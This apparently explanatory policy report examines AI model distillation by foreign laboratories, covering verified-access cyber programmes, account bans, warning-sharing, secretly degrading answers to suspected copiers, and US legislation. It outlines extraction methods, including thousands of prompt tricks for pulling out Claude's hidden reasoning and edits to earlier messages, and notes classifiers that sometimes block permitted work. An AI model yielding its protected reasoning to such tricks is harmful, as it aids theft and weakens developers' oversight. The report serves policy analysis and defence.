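Some of the programme's rules would make rerouting harder. An approved security firm can get permission to use Claude on its clients' behalf, but Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model themselves. A firm that served clients without permission could lose its access, which should discourage approved firms from passing their access on to others. From 15 December, even Defense Access will stop working with API keys, so someone who steals a key from an app's code won't be able to reach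 these abilities with it.

It isn't clear how many people have joined either company's programme, though in April OpenAI was aiming for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Some members use the models heavily. NATO, for example, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

The results are also hard to judge. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures, which come from OpenAI, measure what the model can do, not how many flaws members have fixed. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which is better evidence that approved users are using such models. The best evidence on rerouting is that Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos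 by September, before it opened access to more organisations.

Rejected applicants had few good alternatives in April, but by September they could download GLM-5.3. OpenAI's action plan on cybersecurity says advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before it spreads a "defender's window." If a programme approves people slowly, defenders have less of that time to use the model.

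### Pursuing organisations and sharing warnings

OpenAI tries to close whole networks of accounts at once. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that it has closed tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks, with a marked rise in the summer. These counts reflect OpenAI's effort but don't measure how much access it removed, because users can switch accounts. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to others.

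Closing accounts also can't stop a laboratory from buying other people's conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) considers this problem harder to solve than direct distillation. A government could penalize a laboratory however it got its data, but would need better evidence than a company needs to close an account. In September, OpenAI disclosed a distillation campaign and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

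Distillers spread their requests across several American companies and use software that switches to another route when one is blocked, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Companies can counter this by warning one another. Suppose two companies each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a campaign in a given month. Without sharing, there is a 25% chance that both notice it and can act. If either can alert the other, the chance that both can act rises to 75%.

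One AI company may not see a whole operation. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude to play the invented people, a second company's model to suggest replies for hired humans, and an image model to make the profile pictures. Anthropic sent what it knew to the other AI companies, but hasn't said how much this reduced the studio's activity. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because a false accusation could shut an innocent customer out of every major model.

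### Giving copiers worse data

The three agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. A laboratory that gets slightly worse training data may stay and waste money on it rather than switch to another model, as it would after an obvious refusal. Nobody has published a trial of this method. The agencies report that Chinese companies already test answers for such countermeasures, so it may not work for long.

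Secretly changing a model's answers could do serious damage when the company suspects the wrong person. A programmer might build faulty code into a product without knowing there was a decision to appeal. With Fable's classifiers, users are at least told when a request is blocked.

Hiding a model's full reasoning from everyone avoids the need to identify who is trying to copy it. To test the benefit, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on a teacher model's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and answers that customers normally see. 新智元 reports that the first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, which suggests that the full reasoning is worth protecting.

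OpenAI has also become much better at protecting hidden reasoning. In its internal tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Even 0.2% could be enough for a persistent laboratory. Anthropic caught one sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then using the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. At a 0.2% success rate, about 24 of those tricks would have worked.

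With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Distillers commonly made such edits to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. The change may inconvenience some honest developers, who also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. But it doesn't reveal or depend on anyone's identity, and it works on relay customers as well as direct ones.

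### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026, the White House issued a memo, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, says the memo designated these campaigns a national security threat. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, alter responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. The warning signs they list include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, though an eager new customer might do that too.

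Neither document imposes penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. American firms generally need a licence to supply companies on that list with controlled technology.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo | Treats foreign distillation as a security threat | Issued in April 2026 |
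| Joint advisory | Recommends detection, altered responses and sharing | Published in September 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Requires assessments and a public list of offenders, and authorises sanctions | Approved by a House committee in April, not yet law in mid-November |
| Bill on federal guidance | Has the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation | Proposed in October 2026 |
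| Remote-access rule | Requires licences for chips in some data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains the act's assessments, public list and sanctions. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the act, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A newer bipartisan bill would produce guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation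 attacks*.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the Model Theft Act but thinks it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. An AI company could widen the range of conduct that leads to sanctions by rewriting its terms. IAPS, another think tank, wants the government to consider the Entity List and a 2022 law against intellectual property theft. The House Homeland Security Committee report from November also calls for penalties for illicit extraction. No one has tested whether any of this would deter laboratories, and China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

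None of these measures would make AI companies identify everyone who uses a hosted model, so identity checks remain the companies' own choice.

### Should excluded regions get monitored access?

Qian's evidence supports an argument for offering Chinese users a legal, monitored version of Claude, though Qian doesn't propose lifting the China ban. Most relay customers want a coding tool. If they could buy one directly, relays would lose much of their income, operators would have fewer conversations to sell to laboratories, and fewer people would sell the use of their faces for account verification. Anthropic would also learn more about who its users are. It says that watching researchers use Claude can give early warning of dangerous work, but it can't give that warning about work that has moved to Qwen.

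Legal access would have to be cheap enough to compete with relays, and Anthropic's subscriptions might be. The Chinese government could also refuse to register the service, and registration would give it influence over the service. Without registration, customers would still need a VPN but would no longer need a relay.

Even if Beijing agreed, malicious users might stay on relays to hide their identities. Suppose 100 malicious people want Claude, and each causes 0.54 units of harm through a relay or 0.3 through direct access, the invented figures used earlier. Under the ban, 80 use relays and 20 give up, so the total harm is about 43 units. If legal access led half of the 80 to switch to direct use, and the 20 who had given up also became direct users, harm would fall to about 40. If only a quarter of the 80 switched, harm would rise to about 44. So the benefit depends on how many malicious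 users would accept being monitored. Some might, since Chinese influence operators have used ChatGPT when they could have run a local model.

Defenders of the ban would reply that Anthropic shouldn't help these users at all, monitored or not. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded included surveillance work for the police and apparently for the military. Openly selling Claude in China would make such work easier to start, and Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with intelligence services. SCSP describes how Claude's outputs can train a Chinese model that state agencies later use, and banning the accounts wouldn't undo the training.

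Per-account limits would help but would not stop a large laboratory. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. If Anthropic verified each Chinese customer and allowed each one 200 exchanges a day, Alibaba would need about 15,000 people to match that peak. At $30 for each borrowed identity, the price that traders charged for Worldcoin scans, this would cost about $450,000. Alibaba could afford that, although 15,000 accounts used in the same way would be easy to notice.

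The case for legal access is therefore stronger for an ordinary coding model than for the most capable one, and stronger for individuals than for companies. A company could test it by offering an older model, with its dangerous abilities blocked, in one excluded country. If relay traffic from that country fell sharply and few new harmful users appeared, that would support expanding access. No company has reported trying this, so both sides rely mostly on individual examples.

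### What tighter checks cost honest users

Verified-user programmes collect a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to provide ID and, unless their organisation has an exemption, to let it retain their data. A company that holds confidential client records might have to choose between protecting them with the best model and keeping them away from Anthropic. Users are also at risk if someone steals their identity documents from the firm that stores them.

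The rules favour established organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. An independent researcher, however skilled, can apply only for Defense Access. Review delays also matter, because Mythos Preview was ahead of downloadable models for only four to five months. A two-week review uses up about a tenth of that lead, and a six-week review more than a quarter.

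Approval can be quick. One user, writing on the security website AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the programme the same afternoon. But this is a single case, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how often it wrongly rejects people. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work after approval.

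Researchers in excluded countries lose more, because better credentials can't get them past a country ban. Many use relays instead, and some may then publish results from the wrong model, which could mislead scientists who have never used a relay.
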